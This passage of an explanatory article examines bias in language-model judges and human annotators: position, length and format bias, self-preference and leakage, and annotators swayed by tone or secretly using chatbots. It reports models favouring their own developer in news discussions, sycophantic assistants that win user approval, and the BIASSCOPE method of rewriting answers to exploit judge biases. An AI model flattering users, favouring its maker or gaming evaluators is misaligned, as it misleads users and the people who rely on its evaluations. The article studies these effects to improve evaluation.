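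The judges' accuracy at identifying their students' writing was close to guessing. A small classifier trained for the task identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the students' outputs did carry traces of their training. In a later test, another model rewrote the answers to remove particular features. Removing the style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting cut it to 9.8%. Asking a judge whether it recognises a model's writing is therefore a poor test for leakage.

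A similar pattern may exist among models that handle images. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5 tended to favour its successors and that four Qwen-based models mostly favoured one another. The LLaVA models are also linked through their training data, since LLaVA-OneVision learned partly from image descriptions written by an earlier LLaVA model.

The student models in the experiments had unusually simple training data, whereas most commercial models learn from a mixture of sources. Li and colleagues looked for leakage outside the experiments by comparing rankings on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 is the judge, with those on LMArena, where people vote. Three Vicuna models, which they treat as GPT-4's students, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 than on LMArena. Three models are too few to show that leakage caused the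 difference, and the two leaderboards also use different questions.

### OpenAI's ranking of 15 models

In June 2026, OpenAI used one of its own models to compare its products with competitors'. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers reply to 10,000 prompts from WildChat, the public collection of conversations. GPT-5.4 Thinking then judged whether each reply contained any behaviour it considered misaligned. The judge wasn't told which model had written each reply and had no fixed list of failures to check.

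Both choices were reasonable. Developers disagree about what content is permissible, and a list based on OpenAI's policies would have openly favoured OpenAI's models. But leaving the definition to an OpenAI judge may indirectly introduce the same policies. If OpenAI trained both the judge and the graded model to answer a medical question in a certain way, the judge will probably accept that answer, even if the graded model's identity is hidden.

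Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that their judge may be "marking its own homework" and favoring other OpenAI models. They checked the ranking by repeating it with OpenAI's o3 as the judge. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.971, where 1 means an identical order. Models moved by about half a place on average, and only five of the 105 pairs changed order.

This check can detect a quirk of GPT-5.4 but not a preference that both judges share. Suppose an OpenAI model gives bad replies to 6% of prompts and a competitor's model does so for 5%. If both judges miss a third of the OpenAI model's failures and none of the competitor's, both will produce failure rates of 4% and 5%, and so agree in wrongly ranking the OpenAI model first. The medical study gives some reason to suspect a shared preference, because its two OpenAI judges had the largest self-preference of the eight judges tested.

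The ranking has better support from Petri, a tool Anthropic developed to test models in artificial conversations. For the 11 models in both sets of results, the order agreed in 53 of 55 pairs, with a correlation of 0.973. Petri comes from a competitor of OpenAI and uses different conversations, so a preference for OpenAI's models is much less likely to affect both rankings equally. Sheahan and Carroll say the Petri results may be more balanced towards competitors.

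Even so, rank correlation is not very sensitive to favouritism. If a judge wrongly moved four OpenAI models up one place each, past four different competitors, the correlation with the correct order of 15 models would still be 0.986. A ranking that is almost entirely right could still mislead a customer choosing between two neighbouring models. High correlations are also easier to get when some models are much worse than others, because any competent judge will put those near the bottom.

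OpenAI could test for favouritism more directly by having judges from the other three developers grade a sample of the same replies. It could then compare each model's failure rate across judges, after adjusting for how strict each judge is overall. If only OpenAI's judges were unusually lenient towards OpenAI's models, the quality of the replies would not easily explain the difference.

### What makes a judge independent

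A judge from another company can still make the same mistakes as the model it grades. The Decoder describes research using CAPA, a chance-adjusted measure of how similar two models' errors are. Judge models tended to favour models whose errors resembled their own.

In the leakage experiment, the score between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero for both sets of students, although both models had high scores when paired with Gemini. One explanation is that GPT-4o and Llama reward similar writing, so neither favoured its own student over the other's. If so, a company that replaced GPT-4o with Llama to get an independent judge might have received similar judgments.

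A model from a different family still seems the better starting point. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested whether a second model could correct a Qwen judge given misleading cues. With cues that appealed to authority, a second Qwen model raised accuracy from 66.5% to 74.0%. GPT-4o was the better checker for three of the four kinds of cue, but the best model from outside the family depended on the bias being corrected.

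Judges could also be loyal to a company's reputation rather than to its models' writing. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable when the story was about their own developer. They also tested the models that graded these discussions and found no similar partiality. They note that the judges did not know which company's model had written each reply.

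Which judges are independent of the shoe shop's assistant depends on how the shop built it. If the shop started with a Qwen model and trained it on GPT-written replies, a Qwen judge comes from the same family as the assistant, and a GPT judge comes from the family that wrote its training data. Claude or Gemini would be a better first choice, but neither is certainly independent, because developers rarely publish everything their models learned from. The shop can test a candidate judge by having it grade replies from both the assistant and an unrelated model, then comparing its verdicts with those of other judges and of staff who know the refund policy.

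## How order, length and format sway judges

The way answers are presented can also bias a judge, and choosing one from an unrelated model family does not prevent this. A judge with position bias favours an answer because of where it appears in the order. One with length bias favours or penalises an answer for being long, and one with format bias favours or penalises it for its layout, such as headings and bullet points.

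Testers check for each bias by changing only that feature and seeing whether the verdict changes. For position, they show the judge the same two answers in the opposite order. For length, they pad an answer without adding information, and for format, they turn its bullet points into prose with the same content. Swapping the order is the cleanest test because it leaves both answers intact, whereas padding or reformatting an answer can accidentally make it better or worse.

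### Position bias in 21 judges

Norman and colleagues had 21 judges compare answers from MT-Bench in both orders. For each judge, they calculated

position bias = | share of verdicts won by the first position − 0.5 |

The results ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The study also counted how many verdicts changed when the order was reversed, on MT-Bench and JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder pairs labelled for objective correctness.

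| Judge | Position bias, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

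A judge that changes many verdicts when the answers are swapped can still have a low position bias if about as many changes favour the first position as the second. This was the case for Minimax M2.7. GPT-4o-mini changed three times as many verdicts on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench, which has easier pairs, so a company that checks its judge only on easy pairs may underestimate how often the judge changes its verdicts.

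The highest bias figures are hard to reconcile with the other columns. If every verdict names a winner, a pair whose winner stays the same after the answers are swapped gives each position one win. Changing 18.9% of verdicts could then move the first position's share of wins at most 9.5 points from half, yet Norman and colleagues report 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Ties may explain the gap, because they count as a win for neither position and would pull the first position's share below half even for an unbiased judge. Norman and colleagues also turned off reasoning in models such as GPT-5.4, which may do better with reasoning on.

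Some changed verdicts have nothing to do with order, because judges also change their minds when they see the same prompt twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtracted these:

excess = share of verdicts changed by the swap − share changed by a plain repeat

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CALM, a catalogue of twelve judge biases. In later tests from CALM, swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were 37 and 21. Allowing for chance matters for a judge like Claude Haiku 5.5, which changed about 9% of its verdicts when the same comparisons were simply repeated.

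Position bias is small in recent language-model judges, but it persists in typed decision models, a cheaper alternative that returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The typical typed decision model costs about 1/37 as much per verdict as a 2026 language-model judge. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of these models, and all had a position bias, with an excess of up to 24 in 100, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore the order.

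The way a company reads the judge's verdict can also distort its measurement of position bias. To save money, some evaluation software takes the verdict from the judge's first word, or part of a word, without letting it write a full reply. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that this overstated position bias in every condition they tested, by as much as 42 percentage points. Three Qwen3 judges did not start with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, and forcing a verdict on those pairs returned whichever answer came first. The judges' accuracy barely changed in most conditions, so someone checking only accuracy wouldn't notice the problem.

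### What averaging both orders removes

The 55.4% reversal rate in the four-family panel was an average across judges that ranged from 42.1% for the Qwen judge to 78.8% for the Gemma judge. Awuni and colleagues show that random mistakes alone can't explain a rate above 50%. Suppose a judge prefers one answer but picks it only with probability p each time, independently. It picks different winners in the two orders with probability

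2p(1 − p)

which is at most one half, when p is 0.5. A judge that ignores content and picks the first position with probability q behaves differently. Picking the same position twice means picking different answers, so it reverses with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

The Gemma judge's rate of 78.8% is consistent with picking the first position about 88% of the time. The Qwen judge's rate is below 50%, so it could come from random mistakes, a milder position bias or both.

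The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders and average the verdicts. A judge that always picks the first position then gives each answer one win. But any pair whose verdict changes with the order becomes a tie, even if one answer is clearly better. Suppose the shoe shop's new assistant writes the better reply in 70 of 100 pairs, and the judge picks by position in half of the pairs and judges the rest correctly. The new assistant gets 35 wins from the pairs judged correctly and 25 from the 50 ties, so its win rate is 60% instead of 70%, which halves its lead over an even split.

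Dropping the pairs whose verdicts reverse when the answers are swapped can create a different problem, an unbalanced sample. When Awuni and colleagues did this, their estimate of family preference rose from 6.7 points to 21.1. They do not treat the higher number as a corrected figure, because many more of the remaining pairs came from Qwen than from Gemma.

Whether ties improve the labels depends on how many pairs are really tied. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested the swap on 400 MT-Bench comparisons, of which people had called 24% ties. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people rose from 63.5% to 68.2%. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs in which one answer is always better, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 62.3%.

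That fall looks worse than it is because Soumik counted every tie on LLMBar as wrong. When a judge picks a different winner in each order, exactly one of its verdicts is right, so using a single order would get about half of these pairs right by luck. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports this pattern for four judges on JudgeBench. Their first verdicts were correct on 47% to 51% of the pairs that reversed, close to the expected half, and on 60% to 69% of the others. A tie is a reasonable label for a pair when the judge's verdict depends on the order.

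A company can keep more information by asking how strongly the judge prefers an answer. If a judge gives an answer a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 65%, so that answer wins. Lukassen and colleagues found that, with typed decision models, this averaging changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) similarly adds up the strength of preference in both orders. Most of its judges' reversals were about how informative a summary was, and few were about fluency or coherence.

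Judging both orders doubles the cost. Showing each pair once, in random order, also keeps the order from favoring either assistant in the total, but it doesn't show which verdicts depend on the order.

### Why studies of length disagree

Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation (below 0.011) between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. Soumik found that some judges clearly prefer longer answers while others don't. Researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University found that changing an answer's length reversed GPT-4o's verdict in 36.6% of cases, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*.

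These results can all be true because the studies measured different things. Norman and colleagues compared answers as models had originally written them and calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. Those answers differed in quality as well as length, so the correlation doesn't show how changing only the length would affect a verdict. It could be close to zero if a judge rewarded long answers that were thorough and penalised long answers that rambled.

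Soumik changed the length deliberately. A model expanded 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178, with instructions to add no new facts. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie, so the measure is

length preference = share of pairs won by the longer answer − share won by the shorter

The preference was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut a thorough answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer answer was better. The five judges chose it with 88% to 100% accuracy.

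*Auditing the Judge*, a Microsoft and Yonsei study, introduces HUB-J, a method that rewrites answers on which people and the judge had agreed, then counts how often the judge's verdict changes. If making answers longer changed 18 of 100 verdicts in favour of the longer answer and 18 against it, the reversal rate would be 36%, but the judge would show no net preference for length. GPT-4o could therefore be close to neutral in Soumik's test and still change more than a third of its verdicts in HUB-J's.

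None of the three results settles the matter. The correlations from Norman and colleagues are suspiciously small. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction, so the method of calculation may have cancelled some of the effect. They also tested only one rubric and don't claim to have shown that length bias is gone. In 16 of Soumik's 50 pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original, and Claude's −0.12 is a margin of only six pairs. The HUB-J figures are second-hand, since the paper's abstract gives none. EconoTimes does not report whether longer or shorter answers gained, or how often GPT-4o changed its verdict on unaltered answers.

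Tests suggest that length bias has reversed in newer judges, which now penalize padding. CALM's original length test pads the worse answer, so a bias against padding helps a judge pass. Lukassen and colleagues therefore also padded the better answer. All five 2026 language-model judges then wrongly switched to the worse answer often enough to count as biased, despite instructions to ignore length. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding instead.

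A company may want its judge to penalise padding, since a customer asking about a refund doesn't need three paragraphs on the history of the returns policy. But a judge that prefers a short, unclear reply to a padded, clear one may be penalising padding too heavily, so the rubric should state how much conciseness counts.

### When preferring a layout is fair

To test format bias, Soumik wrote 50 answers in two versions with the same content, one in plain prose and one in Markdown (simple codes for headings, bold text and lists). Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The scores are the share of pairs won by the Markdown version minus the share won by the prose version. The last column comes from 30 of the pairs, which two people also judged.

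| Judge | All topics | Maths | Coding | Creative writing | Chose Markdown in 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.85 | +0.25 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.85 | +0.40 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | +0.90 | 0.00 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.40 | +0.10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.15 | −0.45 | 53% |

GPT-4o's overall score of 0.10 looks nearly neutral because its preference for Markdown in maths offsets its preference for prose in creative writing. This may partly explain the much larger effect that EconoTimes reports from the HUB-J study, where rewriting answers as comprehensive lists reversed 39.4% of GPT-4o's verdicts. A comprehensive list may also cover more ground than the original answer, so the rewriting may have changed the content as well as the format.

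A judge's preference for Markdown can be reasonable, because headings and lists can make a technical answer easier to follow. Most of the judges preferred Markdown more strongly in maths and coding than in creative writing. The concern is whether judges prefer Markdown more than the people who will read the answers do. Soumik's two annotators chose Markdown 57% of the time, well below the rate for four of the five judges. This is thin evidence, because Soumik was one of the annotators and the two agreed on only 53% of pairs. Soumik also doesn't break down their choices by topic, so people might share the judges' preference in maths. People have presentation biases too.

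The right layout also depends on the product. A judge reads the raw text, including the asterisks and hash signs that mark bold text and headings. If the shoe shop's chat window turns these into formatting, a numbered list of steps for returning boots may well deserve a better label than a paragraph, but the same reply deserves a worse label if the window displays them as stray symbols. The shop could label layout separately from whether the reply states the refund policy correctly.

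Soumik recommends converting answers to a common format before judging them, or telling the judge to disregard formatting. Conversion changes what the judge grades, as disguising an answer's author does, so it suits labels about facts better than labels about clarity. An instruction may not be enough, because the 2026 judges penalised padding even when told to ignore length. Asking judges to reason step by step before the verdict reduced the preference for Markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

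### Searching for biases nobody has named

A company can test only for biases it has thought of. HUB-J looks for others in cases where people and judges disagree. According to EconoTimes, the researchers started from 1,830 cases in which human assessments and the judges' verdicts unanimously disagreed. They identified features such as professional tone, which changed 15.4% of verdicts on average, and technical jargon, which changed 8.3%.

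Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, automated the search for biases without new human labels. They started with seven known biases and pairs of answers, one better than the other. A teacher model rewrote each worse answer to appeal to one of those biases, and the judge compared the pair again. When the judge chose wrongly, it had to explain its choice and then elaborate on the explanation. The teacher read these explanations, named possible new biases and merged duplicates.

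The researchers then tested each candidate bias on JudgeBench by having the teacher rewrite the worse answers to exploit it. If the judge then made more errors, they kept the bias and used it in the next round of the search. The biases they found include preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that copy the source text exactly.

The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small models, and the rewrites raised error rates by an average of 6.9 points. The counts and the average are probably both too high. Any increase in errors was enough to keep a candidate, so nearly half of the candidates with no real effect could pass by chance. The average was also measured on the same pairs used to select the biases, which favours candidates that happened to do well on those pairs. And because the teacher rewrote only the worse answers, the search would miss features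 that judges penalise, such as padding, which the 2026 judges penalised.

Lai and colleagues also used the method to build a harder version of JudgeBench, on which four of five powerful models did no better than guessing. Because this version was designed to exploit judges' weaknesses, the result shows that strong judges can be misled, but not how often ordinary answers mislead them.

### Labelling one output at a time

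Most production labels involve a single reply, so position bias between answers doesn't apply. It can arise, though, if a company saves money by asking the judge to label several replies in one prompt. Length and format bias can occur even with a single reply, and Soumik cites earlier studies that found length bias in judges scoring one answer at a time.

Lukassen and colleagues tested only pairs of answers, but they note that five of the nine CALM tests they used can't apply to a model that scores each answer separately, because those tests change the order of the answers or refer to an answer by its label. The other four involve padding, faulty reasoning, fake citations and emotional tone. Tone had the largest effect on typed decision models. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, although the rewrites may also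 have made the answers less clear.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests different kinds of judge for twelve biases and marks those that don't apply to a given design. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the stronger models tested, was highly susceptible to several of them.

Companies often include a few labelled examples in the judge's prompt, and the mix of examples can also bias the judge. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the share of examples that were acceptable answers. When half or fewer were acceptable, the judge's acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the human consensus. When most were acceptable, the rate was 29.5 points too high on one set of questions and 19.5 points too high on another. The paper tested only one set of mostly acceptable examples, so something else about those examples may have contributed. Still, a company that gives its judge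 mostly acceptable examples could undercount failures.

Format bias can also make a new version of an assistant look better than it is. Suppose the shop's judge catches 90% of misstated policies in plain paragraphs but only 80% in replies with headings and lists, and never flags a correct reply. If the old assistant writes plain paragraphs, the new one uses headings and lists, and both misstate the policy in 2% of replies, the measured failure rate falls from 1.8% to 1.6%, an apparent improvement of 11% even though the true rate is unchanged.

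To check for this, the shop could take replies that its staff have already labelled, including plenty of known failures, and rewrite each in the other layout. Staff would need to confirm that the facts are unchanged. The judge would then label both versions, and would label some identical replies more than once to measure how often its labels change even when the text doesn't. The same test works for length, but only if the longer versions make no new claims. Long replies in real traffic usually contain more statements that could be wrong, so a judge may be right to flag them more often.

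## Biases of human annotators

The shoe shop can check its judge against labels from its own staff, but staff make systematic errors too. People use "annotator bias" to mean at least four things. One annotator may be stricter than another. Many annotators may take the same shortcut, such as trusting a confident tone. Annotators may not know enough to tell whether a reply is right. They may also understand the reply but disagree about whether it is acceptable, because they hold different values.

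These problems need different remedies. Statistical methods can correct for an annotator who grades strictly, but not for a shortcut that all annotators take. A company can replace annotators who lack expertise, but a difference in values may not be an error.

### Confident tone and length

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether tone affects how many errors people notice. Language models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative or uncertain, or to use complex or simple language. The experiment covered 1,500 outputs. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers themselves labelled 300 examples for each type of error to estimate the true error rates.

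Crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the text sounded assertive. They also judged outputs that sounded uncertain to be less accurate than ordinary ones, although the researchers found them more accurate, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. In the shoe shop's chats, an annotator might accept "Your refund will arrive on Friday" without checking it, but look up the order record after reading "I think it should arrive on Friday."

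The researchers acknowledge that their own labels are not a neutral standard, and the models they tested are long obsolete. But the finding is about how people read, which probably changes more slowly than models do.

In another experiment, one group of crowdworkers gave 900 outputs an overall score and a second group marked specific errors. Refusals to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors much less. Asking about accuracy separately helps only partly. When Hosking and colleagues swapped in replies to a different request, annotators correctly called them irrelevant but also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, though neither fault depends on the request. The annotators had apparently decided that a reply was bad and then found other faults in it.

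Answer length also biases annotators. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts, GPT-4 and Claude compare twelve kinds of answer, including some with factual errors and some that were correct but short. All tended to favour longer answers, GPT-4 most and the experts least. In GPT-4's comparisons, answers with several minor factual errors earned an Elo rating (a score from pairwise wins, as in chess) of 1206, against 1096 for short, correct ones, which implies that the faulty answer would win about 65% of the time. The crowdworkers' ratings suggested they did little fact-checking, while the experts checked facts imperfectly.

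### Agreement with the user

People also like to be agreed with, which matters most when a company uses customers' ratings as labels. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, two were instructed to be agreeable, and the fourth had no special instructions.

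On five-point scales, people rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary version for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. They did not rate either of the two agreeable versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pushed each version towards a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most agreeable one.

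Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so people in this study did not knowingly choose wrong answers. The accuracy-first version may also have sounded colder, and the study can't separate the effect of that version's tone from the effect of its disagreement. Hired annotators have less at stake than the person in the conversation, so they may show less of this bias, except on topics where they have strong opinions.

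People may not notice when an assistant flatters them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 7% of participants who had used a sycophantic assistant described it in their written comments as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who had used a less sycophantic one. This is weak evidence, since few people in either group raised the subject. Still, a company that trained its assistant to correct customers more often could see its ratings fall while its answers improved.

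### What annotators cannot check

Without specialist knowledge, even careful annotators can't recognise some errors. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) asked data workers to grade a health chatbot's answers. The workers found accuracy hard to assess, even when asked only for a general impression, but felt more confident about clarity, relevance and conciseness. Such a team could easily give high marks to a well-written answer that contains the wrong drug dose.

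Lack of knowledge can also show up as disagreement. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether assistants support people's control over their own decisions, 468 crowdworkers rated 900 replies, with about five ratings per reply. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, individual workers scored only 0.32 against the average of the other workers, while OpenAI's o3 scored 0.58 against the workers' average. The researchers read some of the cases where o3 and the workers differed and tended to side with o3. They suggest that the workers may have lacked knowledge or spent too little time. But they had also designed the test, so they may have interpreted the criteria as o3 did for reasons other than accuracy.

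Experts differ in how well their knowledge fits the task. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared researchers who knew the general area of a report with researchers who specialised in its exact topic. Agreement with the judge on whether answers were relevant was 43.3% for the first group and 54.7% for the specialists. When they disagreed with the judge, both groups kept their own verdict in 15–17% of cases. The less specialised researchers accepted the judge's verdict more often, while specialists tended to call the difference subjective. A company that hires doctors of any specialty to check cancer advice may therefore get labels that agree with its judge partly because general practitioners defer to it.

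### Differences in values

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap and colleagues ran two online studies of how people's identities and beliefs affect what they call toxic. Participants rated posts containing anti-Black language, vulgarity or African American English. Those who were more conservative or scored high on a scale of racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity in the anti-Black posts and more in the posts in African American English. A general correction for strictness would not fix this, because the same people were more lenient about one kind of post and stricter about another.

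A provider's choice of annotators can change the failure rate it measures. Suppose 60% of one group and 20% of another would call a chatbot's joke about religion offensive. If three people vote, a majority will flag the joke about 65% of the time when they come from the first group and about 10% of the time when they come from the second. Hiring more people from the same group would make the verdict more predictable but no more representative of the customers.

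Annotators' personal beliefs should not always influence their labels. If a company's policy forbids racist abuse, an annotator who doesn't recognise such abuse is applying the policy wrongly, as is one who mistakes a dialect for hostility. But if the policy only prohibits "offensive" replies, the company has left whoever does the labelling to decide what counts as offensive.

### Strict and lenient annotators

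A strict annotator gives lower scores than others would, whatever the quality of the output. If the shoe shop's strictest employee grades most of the new assistant's replies, the assistant will look worse than it is.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, estimated strictness from scores that OpenAI had collected earlier. Fifteen trained annotators had rated summaries of 639 news articles on a seven-point scale for accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models. The researchers used a Rasch model, a method from educational testing:

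log(chance of score k / chance of score k − 1) = quality − difficulty of the criterion − annotator's strictness − threshold for score k

A strict annotator needs a better summary to move from a 5 to a 6. In this version of the model, the thresholds between scores also vary by annotator, which reveals those who avoid the ends of the scale. The method works only if annotators' assignments overlap. If only one person grades a batch, low scores could result from a strict annotator or bad summaries.

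At least three of the fifteen annotators were consistently lenient and at least three were mostly strict. One of the strict ones also kept to the middle of the scale. By average score, a model trained on human-written summaries ranked second and one trained on human preferences ranked third, but adjusting for differences between annotators reversed them. A simpler statistical model that ignored strictness also reversed them, so those differences can't fully explain the change. The researchers also fitted the adjustment model separately to each source of summaries, so the adjusted scores may not share a common scale.

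A company can avoid much of the problem by assigning outputs to annotators at random, so that strict and lenient people grade both versions. It still has to decide how strict the grading should be.

### Fatigue, pay and unclear guidelines

Fatigue from the work can also distort labels. Researchers sometimes try to limit fatigue without measuring it. Hosking and colleagues showed annotators two outputs at a time because they expected five to be too tiring, and *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) limited each crowdworker to 20 texts.

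If annotators miss more errors as they tire, an assistant graded later in the day can look better than it is. Suppose annotators catch 90% of misstated policies in the morning and 70% in the afternoon, and never flag a correct reply. If they grade the old assistant in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, and both misstate the policy in 2% of replies, the measured error rate falls from 1.8% to 1.4%. Mixing the two assistants' replies throughout the day would prevent this. Spreading known failures evenly through a shift would show whether annotators miss more of them towards the end.

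Paying by the label can have a similar effect. At ten cents a label, an annotator who takes two minutes to check the order record earns $3 an hour, and one who skims each reply in 20 seconds earns $18. Since most production replies are fine, the annotator who skims will usually be right.

Unclear guidelines are common even in published research. *Thomson* cites an analysis that found at least one of eight kinds of flaw in 77% of evaluation guidelines from major language-technology conferences. The flaws included ambiguous definitions, unclear rating scales and missing edge cases. They also included ethical oversights, so the share with ambiguous wording is probably lower than 77%.

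Training annotators does not make up for a rule missing from their guidelines. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) describes annotators who spent a semester learning to identify sentences that express an evaluation, with homework and group discussions. Their guidelines did not say whether an implied evaluation counted, and afterwards the researchers could not tell what the annotators had been responding to. The paper recommends asking annotators to mark the exact words behind each label. At the shoe shop, the marked words would show whether an annotator flagged a reply for its deadline or for its advice to call the bank.

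### Annotators who secretly use language models

An annotator can save time by pasting a reply into a chatbot and copying its verdict. The company then pays for a human label that a language model produced, without knowing which model or prompt was used.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk et al., 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen answers that they believed came from a language model. Because this figure counts researchers, it is weak evidence of how many workers use language models. The paper cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the platform Prolific said they used language models for open-ended questions. An earlier estimate for writing tasks was 30–40%.

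These figures may not apply to labelling. Choosing a label takes less effort than writing an answer, so annotators have less reason to get help, but they are also less likely to be caught. The researchers in the survey mostly relied on a machine-like writing style and suspiciously fast work as clues, and a label such as "policy misstated" has no writing style to check. Supervisors could check a written reason if they required one, but annotators could use a chatbot to write that too. Even among the 155 researchers, nine admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

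Covert use is especially harmful when a company is testing a judge. Suppose honest annotators would agree with the judge on 70% of outputs, but 34% of the labels are secretly copies of that same judge's verdicts. Measured agreement would be

0.66 × 70% + 0.34 × 100% = 80%

and the judge would seem much better than it is. Copies from a different model would raise agreement less, but the two models might share biases. Open use of a model has a similar effect, as *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found when it showed model suggestions to crowdworkers and then scored the model against their labels.

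Supervised staff on company computers have fewer opportunities to do this than anonymous crowdworkers. Where the work can't be supervised, reasonable deadlines and fair pay may help, but the evidence is little more than the opinion of two survey respondents.

### When disagreement is not an error

Companies often take a majority vote among annotators and treat the minority as mistaken. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues against this for subjective tasks, even with expert annotators, because their disagreements can reflect real differences in interpretation that a vote would erase.

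Some disagreement between annotators comes from the text itself. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, 165 American crowdworkers annotated texts from earlier research papers. Half were texts on which language models had agreed most, and half were texts on which they had agreed least. The crowdworkers also disagreed more about the texts on which the models had agreed least. Since people and models tended to disagree about the same texts, a company could use disagreement among several language-model judges to find unclear cases for its staff to discuss.

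The same experiment suggests that some crowdworkers simply made errors. On both easy and hard tasks, agreement between the models and the other human coders closely followed agreement among those coders, while the crowdworkers agreed with the coders less. Ambiguity can't easily explain why the crowdworkers did worse even on the easy tasks, so some of them were probably careless or had misunderstood the instructions.

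When two annotators disagree about a label, the shoe shop can ask both for their reasons and then give them the same facts. If one of them changes the label after seeing that the parcel never arrived, the first label was an error. If they agree on the facts but disagree about whether the policy covers lost parcels, the shop needs a clearer rule. If they agree on the facts and the rule but one still finds the reply rude, the shop should record the disagreement.

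Discarding items on which annotators disagree makes the test easier. In the four-family study, Awuni and colleagues used only the pairs on which both annotators agreed as their human reference. The panel of judges matched 57.1% of the agreed labels, while always giving the most common label would have matched 42.1%. Both figures exclude the disputed pairs, about a third of the total, which were presumably harder.

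### More than one reasonable label

A single annotator can find two labels reasonable for the same item. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). Most labelling tasks force the annotator to choose one label, so the resulting data don't show whether the annotator firmly preferred that label or picked it arbitrarily.

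A user asks a chatbot for a birthday message to an old friend, and it writes, "Happy 40th, you useless old goat. Nobody thought you'd last this long, and some of us had money on it." The rubric forbids abuse aimed at a person. The message is abuse if it would hurt the friend and a joke if the two always talk this way, but an annotator can't tell which from the conversation.

Suppose 100 annotators grade the message once each and two judges grade it 100 times each. When forced to choose, the undecided annotators split evenly. Judge A always chooses "harassment" when it is uncertain, and Judge B is never uncertain.

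| | Only "harassment" is reasonable | Only "acceptable" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Chooses "harassment" when forced | Considers "harassment" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 20 | 50 | 30 | 35 | 50 |
| Judge A | 20 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
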